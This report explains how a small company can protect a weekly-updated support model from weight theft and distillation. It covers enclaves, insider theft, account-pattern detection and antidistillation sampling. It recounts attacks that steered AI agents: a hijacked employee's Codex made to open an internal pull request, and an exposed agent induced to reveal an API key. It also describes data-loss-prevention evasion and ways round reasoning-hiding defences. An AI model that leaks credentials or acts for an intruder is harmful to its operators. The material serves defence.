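Weekly updates complicate step 4. If the measurement covers the weights as well as the software, it changes every Monday and someone has to update the approved list. If it covers only the software, the list stays the same, but the attestation no longer shows which weights the server is running. The usual solution is to include the signature check in the measured software, so the company knows that the enclave will load only weights the company has signed.

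Running a language model inside an enclave slows it only slightly. Zhu and colleagues tested Nvidia's H100 graphics processors in 2024 with and without their confidential mode, and found that the mode slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%. The slowdown was almost zero for larger models and longer texts. Most of the delay came from moving encrypted data between the main processor and the graphics processor, and very little from the calculation. The study measured only models answering questions, so it doesn't show how much an enclave would slow training, which involves far more traffic between processors.

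Physical access to the machine remains a weakness. In October 2025, academic researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory using equipment that cost less than $1,000. They recovered attestation keys from Intel systems and signing keys that software was using inside the protected area on AMD systems. With an attestation key, an attacker can make an ordinary computer look like a genuine enclave, and an owner who trusts that computer will send it every weekly update. The company should therefore care who can open the server's case and accept attestations only from machines it knows.

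An enclave also protects only the copy inside it. If the Monday training job runs on ordinary machines, a thief can steal the weights from those machines instead. A thief could also take a decrypted backup or a copy that the company installs on a customer's own hardware. Once a working copy is outside the enclave, the owner has to rely on contracts or on a lock to protect it.

### The Google engineer who took the blueprints

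The best-documented theft from a leading AI developer was by an employee who had permission to see what he took. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on software for its supercomputing data centres. The Justice Department says his job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware, the software platform and the AI models they supported.

He began uploading files to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued for almost a year. Prosecutors said he copied text from Google source files into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded the PDFs. TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* quotes the department's allegation that this got past Google's data loss prevention systems, which are meant to detect confidential material leaving the network.

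The original charges in March 2024 mentioned more than 500 files. The Justice Department announced a second indictment in February 2025 that raised this to more than 1,000, and the evidence at trial covered more than 2,000 pages. The department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists secrets about Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a custom network card, but doesn't mention model weights. Ding took plans for the hardware and software used to make and run models. Such plans can be useful for years, and they fit in a set of PDF files.

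Around June 2022 he was discussing becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, Rongshu, and in 2023 he founded another, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports prosecutors' claim that he had an intern use his Google badge while he was in China, to make it look as if he was at the office. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

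On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In June, Judge Vince Chhabria refused him a new trial but put off deciding one question about the espionage charges. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes the judge as saying the evidence was overwhelming that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan.

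To convict Ding of economic espionage, the prosecution also had to prove that he meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. On 20 August the judge ruled that it hadn't and threw out all seven espionage counts, but found enough evidence for the trade-secret counts, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) and The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* report. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as finding no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. Timing also mattered, because Ding applied for a government-sponsored talent programme only in late 2023, months after the uploads for which the jury had convicted him.

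On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to 12 months less one day in prison and two years of supervised release. The judge said the standard range of zero to six months didn't reflect how serious the theft was, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reports. He is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

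A limit on outgoing data wouldn't have caught Ding, because a few thousand pages are tiny compared with a model. An enclave wouldn't have caught him either, because he was allowed to read the documents. But an insider at the accounting company with the same access for the same length of time could have collected 49 weekly update files, each small enough to look like ordinary work. Simpler controls might have helped, such as blocking personal cloud accounts on company laptops, reviewing who still needs access, and comparing badge records with where people are.

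Those controls are also useful in court. US law protects information as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company that lets everyone in the office read its old checkpoints may find it harder to win a case over a stolen one.

### A way in through the help forum

Outsiders can also use an insider's permissions. In July 2026, three researchers at Hacktron AI, a security start-up, set out to find weaknesses at leading AI companies. They describe the result in *Hacking OpenAI* (2026).

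They started with OpenAI's public help forum, which another company, Discourse, hosts. On 25 July they used a flaw in the forum's image-processing software to take control of its server. A second flaw, in the way OpenAI's services share a login, then let them into the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had used the forum. Codex is OpenAI's coding assistant, and one employee had connected it to the company's code repositories.

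The researchers got that employee's Codex to open a pull request, a proposal to change code, in OpenAI's main internal repository, and stopped there. They had reached the repository less than 72 hours after their first discovery. OpenAI fixed its side of the problem about 14 hours after their first report and paid them $6,500, though it noted that its reward programme excluded testing of the forum.

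The researchers reached the forum server, employee accounts and a place to propose changes to internal code. They say they deliberately viewed no internal code, and their account doesn't mention model weights. NDTV Profit's *Researchers Used Anthropic's Claude To Hack Into OpenAI*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, describes the test as giving them access to internal code. That is fair in the sense that they could have read it. A proposed change does nothing until someone accepts it, so a second reviewer is valuable if the repository contains code that handles the weights.

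The attack's low cost is the most worrying part for a small company. The researchers used Claude models to write much of the attack. An older version had struggled over several sessions, but a newer one succeeded within hours of its release. The team's wider two-month project, which also covered Slack, Meta and others, used less than $3,000 of AI computing, though that figure excludes the time of the researchers, who were skilled. RAND set its budgets in 2024, and attackers in the second class may now be capable of attacks that once belonged in the third, so an owner who chose a security level then should check it again.

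### Whether anyone has stolen a frontier model's weights

No leading developer appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a complete set of weights from one of its closed frontier models. Such a theft could still have happened, because copying a file leaves the original in place. The developer may never notice, and one that does has commercial reasons to say little.

Weights have also leaked in less dramatic ways. In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to its first LLaMA models, and within days someone had posted the files online for anyone to download. In January 2024, a model called Miqu appeared online. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed version of an old Mistral model and that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Mistral had built the original by retraining Meta's Llama 2.

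Both leaks involved copies that the developer had given to other people, and Miqu was also an old version. A company that updates its model weekly creates more old versions and more copies in other people's hands. The accounting company should know which customers and contractors have ever received a checkpoint. When it sends them a new one, it should ask them to return the old ones or prove they have deleted them.

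### What EU law requires

Since August 2025, Article 55(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

The support model is well below this. A common estimate of training computation is six calculations per weight for every token of training text. If the developer of the original 14-billion-weight model trained it on 15 trillion tokens, that comes to

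6 × 14 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹² ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴,

or about an eighth of the threshold. The weekly updates add very little.

The Act doesn't define "adequate", but the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the European Commission published in July 2025 to help providers comply, gives more detail. Companies that sign the Code must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. They should keep a register of every device and location that stores unpublished weights, encrypt those weights in storage and transit, decrypt them only in temporary memory, and review access permissions at least every six months. They should also use enclaves with attestation while the weights are in use. Signatories may use other measures that achieve the same aims.

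A register of where the weights are stored is easy to keep for a fixed model, but it has to be automatic for a model that changes every five hours, because a person would be recording new files all day. The Code's security commitment lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so it covers a forgotten checkpoint on a test machine as well as the version in service.

The commitment has an exception for any model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. Open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, so an old checkpoint could lose this protection quickly, even if it contains years of private learning that a competitor would pay for. The exception makes sense for a law about public safety, since criminals could use the open model instead. An owner who wants to protect the commercial value of an old checkpoint has to set a stricter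 rule.

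## Detecting attempts to copy a model through its answers

Even if the accounting company secured its weight files perfectly, anyone with a customer account could still extract the model through its answers. The company receives every question a rival asks, but any one of them could have come from an honest customer, so it has to judge accounts by their patterns of use.

### The campaigns Anthropic disclosed

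On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the accounts broke its regional restrictions as well as its terms of service.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities it tried to copy | Why Anthropic blames this developer |
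|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions | Request metadata led to specific researchers there |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step tasks with software tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools | Request metadata, technical traces of its infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

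Request metadata is information sent with a question, such as the time and the software used to send it. Anthropic also compared internet addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic has high confidence in all three attributions. Its post describes the evidence but doesn't include it, so outsiders can't check the evidence themselves. Anthropic gives no estimate of how much the copying improved the three developers' models.

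Even a small campaign can be useful to the copier. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, compared with about four-fifths for MiniMax. Some of DeepSeek's requests had Claude grade answers against set criteria, which produces rewards for reinforcement learning. Others had it write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which lets another model learn the method as well as the result. Google reported an attack on its Gemini model that involved only 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare.

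The 24,000 accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a programmer could reach in a few weeks of ordinary work. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, so those must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each.

The developers got access through commercial resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

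### Copying that keeps up with the updates

Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which suggests that copying can continue as a model is updated.

A copier who ignores the support model's weekly updates gets a blend of old versions, but one who notices each update can keep training the substitute on the newest answers. Suppose the first copy took 100,000 questions and an update changes the answers on 3% of topics. If the copier knows which topics changed, about 3,000 questions will bring the substitute up to date. Updating a copy can therefore be much harder to detect than making one, so the company's best chance of noticing is during the first large collection of answers.

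Unlike Anthropic, which announces its new models, the accounting company changes its model every week without telling anyone. A copier would have to repeat old questions to discover each change. The company knows when each update reached its servers, so it can look for accounts that repeat old questions or change subject right after each one. Some honest customers do this too, especially those who have built software on the model and want to check that it still works.

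### What the US agencies reported

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory on the copying of US models, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three developers that Anthropic had accused. The agencies say that the six firms have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the core of how the firms develop models.

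According to the agencies, the firms buy access from resellers known as "transfer stations" and share premium subscriptions among teams of developers. A subscription has a fixed monthly price, whereas model developers usually charge by the token for use of an API, the interface through which software sends questions to a model. A team that uses a subscription to its limit can therefore pay much less per answer than it would through an API.

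Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the signals that the agencies want developers to watch for:

- use around the clock, without idle periods or normal human variation;
- new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum usage;
- an unusual balance between subscription and API use;
- coordinated behaviour across a pool of accounts;
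- sudden changes in the metadata that identifies a user.

None of these signals depends on what the model was trained on, so a developer can use them for every new version without redesigning the detector.

The agencies recommend that developers detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers, and share what they find with cloud companies and other developers. Sharing helps because a copier can spread one campaign over several providers, each of which sees only a fraction of it.

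SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) objects that the agencies don't specify who should organise the sharing or what legal protection competitors would have. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already started exchanging data on copying attempts in April through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. A small firm like the accounting company isn't a member and would have to ask its cloud provider for warnings.

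### How strong the evidence is

The agencies say in their advisory that DeepSeek distilled US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the models they list include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek can't have used either to train the original R1, which came out in early 2025.

The mistake may be innocent. DeepSeek kept releasing new versions under the V3 name, including V3.2, so the agencies may have combined several versions or ended the period too early. The mistake doesn't disprove the accusation, but it leaves readers unable to tell which US model's answers went into which DeepSeek model.

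The list for Moonshot has a different weakness. It includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes for anyone to download. Nobody needs a fraudulent account to train on its answers, so it doesn't belong in a list of restricted capabilities extracted without permission.

The agencies also say that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that the agencies present this as an inference, without direct evidence that the state directed anything. The advisory is also not fully independent of the companies' own claims, since it repeats the claim that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours and cites industry disclosures about resellers' networks.

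The most disputed case is Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop it. The Insider reports that a screenshot of K3 calling itself Claude spread on social media. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers. Researchers objected that the US had provided no evidence of distillation (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

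K3's confusion about its name suggests that its training data included text written by Claude. It doesn't show who collected that text, because people post conversations with Claude online and others may sell them.

Moonshot denied that K3's gains came from distillation and credited changes to the model's architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation mainly affects post-training, the stage that refines how a model performs particular tasks. The denial and the accusation could both be partly true, since a developer could improve a model's architecture and still use answers from another developer's model in post-training.

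The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’* reports that Moonshot declined to comment to AFP after the advisory. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai didn't immediately respond to questions from the Associated Press, according to an AP report carried in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the US used them to suppress Chinese firms. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning credited China's progress in AI to its own scientific strength.

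VOA reports that in September Anthropic said it had disrupted further attempts to copy its models by several Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Zhipu (also called Z.ai). OpenAI said it had stopped an effort to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

Some of the best evidence that the practice is widespread comes from China. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The documents describe researchers using US models to produce training material and companies building software to automate the work. Chinese developers have very likely collected US models' answers on a large scale, but it is much less certain how much those answers contributed to any particular model.

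### From one question to a group of accounts

A single question rarely shows that someone is copying a model. Anthropic gives an example of a prompt that copiers used repeatedly. It tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, but many honest users write similar prompts. A request to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer is more suspicious, though a teacher might want the same thing. An honest user and a copier could also ask the support model the same question about payroll tax.

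One account's history is more informative. Suppose two customers each ask the support model 200 questions a day. The first is a bookkeeping firm. Its questions follow the tax calendar and stop at weekends, and it often asks again when an answer doesn't help. The second customer works through payroll, sales tax and pensions in order, is still asking questions at four on Sunday morning, and never follows up on an answer.

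The accounting company can also compare a customer's questions with that customer's activity in its software. If an account has asked 10,000 payroll questions but has no employees on its payroll, the company has reason to call the customer. This gives the smaller company an advantage over a general AI provider, which usually has no such record of its customers' business.

A careful copier will spread questions across many accounts, so the company should also look at groups of accounts. Suppose the company raises an alarm when an account asks more than 500 questions in a day. A copier with 150 accounts can ask 40 questions a day from each without setting it off. That is 6,000 questions a day, enough to collect 100,000 answers in 17 days.

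To find such a group, the company can treat each account as a point and draw a line between two points when the accounts share something unusual, such as:

- a payment card or similar registration details;
- an internet address;
- bursts of activity at the same moments;
- questions built from the same template with different details filled in.

It then adds up the questions within each connected group and applies the alarm to the total. Anthropic detected accounts in DeepSeek's traffic that shared payment methods and showed identical patterns and coordinated timing. The data-analyst prompt became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

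Grouping accounts also helps the company respond. A copier can replace a single banned account the same day, but the company can act against all 150 at once if it waits until it has identified the whole group. Evidence from a group of accounts is also easier to explain to a court or a cloud provider than one customer's odd working hours.

A trait shared by many accounts may have an innocent explanation. An accountancy practice with 150 employees may use one office network and one payment card, and its staff may all paste the same opening sentence into their questions. The AI company should look for several kinds of link before it concludes that a group is copying the model. A named contact at the practice can often confirm whether the use is legitimate.

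Copiers try to make their requests harder to link by spreading them over more accounts and providers, removing identifying details and mixing in ordinary traffic. It's harder for them to hide how many answers they need, because a useful substitute requires answers on many topics. The total number of different questions therefore remains a good signal even when individual accounts look normal.

Weekly updates make it harder to define normal use. If Monday's update teaches the model to ask a clarifying question before it answers, every conversation gets longer on Tuesday, and an alarm based on last month's lengths flags every account. The company can avoid this by comparing each account with similar accounts in the same week. It should also keep an older baseline, because an alarm whose baseline is reset every week will miss someone who copies the model while increasing traffic slowly.

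A copier's questions can also end up in the model's training data. The company trains on each week's tickets, so 100,000 artificial payroll questions would adapt the model to demand that doesn't come from real customers. The engineers should leave conversations from suspicious accounts out of the Monday training run until someone has reviewed them, even if the evidence is too weak to close the accounts.

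### Why most alarms can be false

Copiers are rare among a large provider's customers, so even a good detector can accuse many more honest customers than copiers. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, which is an assumption, and 24,000 of them are fraudulent, as in Anthropic's disclosure. A detector flags 90% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It finds

0.90 × 24,000 = 21,600 fraudulent accounts,

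but it also flags

0.01 × 9,976,000 = 99,760 honest ones.

Only 21,600 of the 121,360 flagged accounts, about 18%, are guilty. If a person needs ten minutes to check each account, checking them all would take more than 20,000 hours, about a year's work for ten people.

| Honest accounts wrongly flagged | Number of honest accounts flagged | Fraudulent accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are guilty |
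|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,760 | 21,600 | 18% |
| 0.1% | 9,976 | 21,600 | 68% |
| 0.01% | 998 | 21,600 | 96% |

Reducing false alarms raises the share of flagged accounts that are fraudulent far more than catching the last few copiers would. If the first detector caught every fraudulent account but still wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones, that share would rise only from 18% to 19%.

A detector can reduce the share of honest accounts it flags by requiring two independent signs, such as activity at unusual hours and a link to a suspicious group. If each sign appears in 1% of honest accounts, both appear in 0.01%. But the detector also misses more copiers. If each sign appears in 90% of copiers' accounts, both appear in 81%, or 19,440 accounts, and about 95% of the flagged accounts belong to copiers.

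The signs are rarely independent. A large customer is likely to work unusual hours and have many linked accounts. If a tenth of the honest accounts with the first sign also have the second, both signs appear in 0.1% of honest accounts, and the guilty share of accounts with both signs falls to about 66%. A second sign is therefore most useful when ordinary heavy use doesn't cause it. For the accounting company, one such sign is an account that asks about payroll but has no employees.

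The right response depends on these percentages. If a provider closes every flagged account when 18% of them belong to copiers, it will lose four to five honest customers for each copier it removes. Asking those accounts to verify their identity does much less harm. SecureWorld makes a similar point about secretly altering answers, because a detector can mistake a large business or a researcher running tests for a copier, and that customer may never learn why the answers got worse.

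A small company gets a lower share of correct alarms but has fewer to check. If the accounting company has 4,000 accounts and two of them are copying the model, the first detector will flag about 40 honest accounts and probably both copiers. Only about 5% of those alarms are correct, but the support team can call all 42 customers in a couple of days.

### A stolen key that nobody missed

Heavy normal use can hide even large amounts of abuse. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lost an API key in March 2026. An API key is a secret string that identifies a customer to a provider, so anyone who has it can send questions as that customer.

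METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A software flaw silently switched off the login check and exposed the server to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server, got an agent to reveal a key, and used it over the next three weeks to consume about $600,000 worth of credits. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes that no sensitive information was lost.

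METR gives several reasons why it didn't notice sooner. Its evaluations normally use huge numbers of tokens, and its staff were used to seeing false error messages about usage limits. Its internal dashboard didn't show all users when requests were hitting those limits. The model's developer had also provided the credits for free, so METR received no bill, and it couldn't set a spending limit on the key.

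METR doesn't say what the attacker used the answers for, so this may have had nothing to do with distillation. But a copier could use a stolen key in the same way, and the provider would see an established customer with a real name and a history of enormous, irregular traffic. Checks on new accounts wouldn't help, and the usual signs of copying, such as activity through the night, would be normal for that customer.

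The accounting company probably has a customer like this, perhaps a payroll bureau that sends thousands of automated questions at the end of each month. The company could give the bureau a separate key for each program, with a spending limit and an expiry date. It could also send the bureau a weekly summary of its usage, since only the bureau knows how many questions it meant to ask. METR has since added spending alerts where possible and begun monitoring its keys for unusual use.

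### Conversations collected from honest customers

A copier can also avoid asking the model any questions by buying records of other people's conversations with it. Real customers asked the questions in these records for their own purposes, from accounts that are used at normal hours, paid for separately and unconnected to each other. The copying begins later, when someone uses the records to train a model on a computer the owner can't see.

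Account monitoring can't detect this purchase because every customer is genuine and it leaves no trace in the owner's traffic.

Resellers are an obvious place to collect such records, since their customers' questions and the model's answers pass through their systems. Suppose customers ask the support model 40,000 questions a week, and a tenth come through a consultancy that does its clients' bookkeeping. If the consultancy keeps every exchange, it will have 208,000 after a year, more than the roughly 150,000 that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek.

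The copier also learns which questions to ask from bought conversations, because a year of real customers' questions shows which parts of payroll tax confuse small businesses. If the consultancy keeps collecting conversations, its records will include answers from each new version of the model without anyone having to look for changes.

The copier can't choose the questions, however. It gets hundreds of answers about the same popular tax form and perhaps none about an obscure pension rule, and it can't ask the model to explain its reasoning in a form suited to training. A copier that wants to copy the whole model may have to fill the gaps with its own queries, which the company can look for.

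Contracts are the main defence. The company can forbid customers and resellers from selling conversations or using them to train other models, and can ask resellers how long they keep records. A watermark in the answers might later help identify a model trained on them, if the watermark carries over during training.

### Whether distillation is theft

Reuters states that distillation isn't illegal, but US officials object to particular ways of doing it. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions for covert, industrial-scale distillation that crosses "the line into IP theft", without saying where the line is. US and Chinese officials discussed the subject in Chengdu the same month. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique but said it was open to acting against real theft of intellectual property. *Washington Is Not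 Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, by mid-October, the US hadn't responded to the distillation allegations by putting any Chinese model developers on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it.

The owner's simplest legal claim is usually breach of contract, because providers' terms commonly forbid customers from using the answers to train a competing model. But someone who buys old conversations may never have agreed to those terms. A copyright claim is doubtful in the US, where copyright protects only work with a human author. A trade-secret claim is also difficult, since a company can hardly call an answer secret after giving it to a customer, though the claim is stronger for reasoning that the company deliberately hides.

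China's Commerce Ministry accuses the US of double standards. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes the ministry's claim that US companies have themselves disclosed distilling many Chinese models. The ministry also accuses the US of using security agencies to serve private commercial interests, according to the summary of its statement in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*.

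The comparison with Chinese models is weaker than it sounds. Many Chinese developers publish their weights and permit others to build on them, and DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows distillation. A US company that distils R1 therefore has its owner's permission, while Anthropic gave no such permission to the developers it accuses.

Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used output from OpenAI, another US company, to train its models. The agencies list xAI's Grok among the victims of Chinese distillation.

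Critics also say that the companies complaining about distillation built their own models from other people's books, articles and code, often without asking. Authors sued Anthropic over this, and in 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims about pirated books.

AI developers reply that training on published text is fair use, an exception in US copyright law, because the model learns from the text to produce something new. In the Anthropic case, a US judge accepted this argument for the training but not for the library of pirated books the company kept. Anthropic also objects to distillation because the copiers got access through fraudulent accounts and in breach of its terms. Authors can answer that piracy is an improper way to get access too, and that a chatbot may compete with their work as a distilled model competes with Claude.

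A company's complaint about how someone gained access to its model is stronger than its complaint that they trained on the model's answers. The company can object to false identities and broken agreements whatever it thinks about training on other people's work. It's much harder to argue that learning from a model's answers is theft while learning from an author's book is not.

The accounting company could face the same charge on a smaller scale, because its model learned from its customers' tickets. Before it accuses a rival of training on its answers, it should check that its own contracts allowed it to train on those tickets.

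## Making answers less useful for training a copy

A careful copier can get past account monitoring, and monitoring can't detect someone who buys customers' old conversations. The accounting company can still make its answers less useful for training a copy by returning less detail, hiding the reasoning behind an answer, or altering the text so that a model trained on it learns badly. All three methods also affect honest customers, and Zhao and colleagues describe the trade-off between protecting a model and keeping it useful as a critical difficulty for defences against extraction.

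### Why some outputs teach more than others

Suppose the support model sorts tickets by department and gives one ticket a 62% probability of belonging to payroll, 35% to tax and 3% to pensions. If the company returns only the most likely department, someone copying the model learns only that it chose payroll. If the company returns all three percentages, they also learn that tax was a plausible second choice. A ticket that scored 98% for payroll would get the same one-word answer, but a copy trained on the percentages can learn the difference between the two tickets.

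For each token it writes, a language model calculates a probability for every possible token, often more than 100,000 of them. The full probabilities therefore contain far more information than the text. Few customers need them, so withholding them is usually the least disruptive defence. It would, however, affect a customer who uses the probabilities to decide which support tickets a person should check.

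A copier can also learn a lot from a model's written reasoning. Many models work through a problem in text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The answer "The tax is $340" applies to one employee, but the steps that lead to it show how to calculate the tax for others. A model's explanation of how it grades other answers is valuable for the same reason. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), copiers ask for the whole grading method instead of a score, which gives them the model's criteria and the way it finds errors.

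### Hiding the reasoning

*DistillGuard* (2026) describes two simple ways to return less of a model's output. One removes the reasoning and sends only the final answer. The other limits each response to 512 or 1,024 tokens instead of 4,096. The length limit is cruder because it can cut off the last step of an explanation that a customer needs.

Large developers usually show the full answer and a summary of the reasoning. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, measured how much a copier can still learn from these. They chose to copy DeepSeek's R1 because it shows its full reasoning, so they could hide it and compare the results. They trained two small open models, one Qwen and one Llama, on different parts of R1's output. In some runs, a helper model first reconstructed plausible reasoning from whatever was still visible. The helper had learned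 to do this from the output of a much weaker reasoning model.

The table shows the percentage of questions each small model answered correctly. MATH500 consists of competition mathematics, and JEEBench covers physics, chemistry and mathematics.

| What the small model trained on | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.2 | 28.3 | 42.1 | 16.6 |
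| Answers | 61.0 | 21.6 | 44.0 | 17.2 |
| Answers and summaries | 63.0 | 24.0 | 45.8 | 18.2 |
| Answers, with reasoning reconstructed from them | 66.4 | 29.7 | 44.8 | 16.3 |
| Answers, with reasoning reconstructed from answers and summaries | 71.8 | 36.3 | 50.2 | 24.2 |
| Answers and R1's real reasoning | 72.2 | 43.7 | 59.6 | 23.8 |

Training on answers alone improved Llama by less than two points and made Qwen worse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that hiding the reasoning doesn't prevent copying, even without a summary. Their results support this much better when summaries are available. When the helper had only the answers, neither model did much better than before training. Most of the gain came from the summaries, so an owner whose customers don't need them has a good reason to leave them out.

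The results for GPT-5.4 mini, a commercial model, are also less alarming than they first appear. Collecting 10,000 responses cost $173.28. When the helper's training data came from R1, Qwen scored 43.7% on JEEBench, the same score it reached when trained on R1's own reasoning without GPT. When the helper's data came from the weaker model, Qwen scored 31.6%, about three points above its starting score.

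However, a serious copier would keep training the student model. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. A Llama model trained on reasoning reconstructed from summaries at first did worse than one trained on the full reasoning. After reinforcement learning, the two did essentially equally well, and both did better than a model trained only with reinforcement learning. The team got similar results with summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini.

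Their explanation is that a model can learn from rewards only if it sometimes succeeds. Training on another model's reasoning, even a rough reconstruction of it, increases the number of problems a student model can solve at least once in many attempts. Reinforcement learning then makes those successes more frequent. The students in these experiments had at most 3 billion weights and learned only mathematics, so the result may not hold for larger models or other subjects.

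Reconstructed reasoning can also harm a student. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared training text from two processes that differed only in whether the model writing the reasoning was given the answer beforehand. Giving it the answer lowered the student's MATH-500 score by 16.2 points, mostly because the model stated the answer early instead of working it out. Copiers therefore need a good way to reconstruct reasoning, and the methods are improving. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) presents a method that learns patterns of reasoning from several other models.

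An owner who hides a model's reasoning should also keep that reasoning on the owner's servers. Some providers send it to the customer's software in encrypted form. Javaheri and colleagues describe an attack that recovered the encrypted reasoning by getting a weaker model from the same provider to read it out. Google had blocked the attack on Gemini by the time of their experiments.

### Antidistillation sampling

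A developer could also keep showing the reasoning but make it bad training material. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known method. A language model writes one token at a time, picking each at random according to its probabilities. The method shifts these probabilities towards tokens that the model could plausibly have written anyway but that would make a copier's model worse.

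In distillation, the model being copied is the teacher and the copier's model is the student. The owner doesn't know which student a copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy, as a stand-in. The teacher then picks its next token x with probability

P(x) = (1/Z) × exp( log p(x)/τ + λH(x) ).

The terms mean the following:

- p(x) is the probability the teacher would normally give x after the text so far, so this term keeps the writing sensible;
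- τ is the temperature, which makes the choice more random as it rises;
- H(x) is the estimated harm to a student that trains on x, and is negative if x would help the student;
- λ sets how much weight the harm receives, and at zero the teacher writes normally;
- Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1.

To measure harm directly, the owner would have to train the proxy a little on each candidate token, then see how much worse it did on a test, such as a set of mathematics problems. This would be far too slow, because there are 100,000 candidates for every token.

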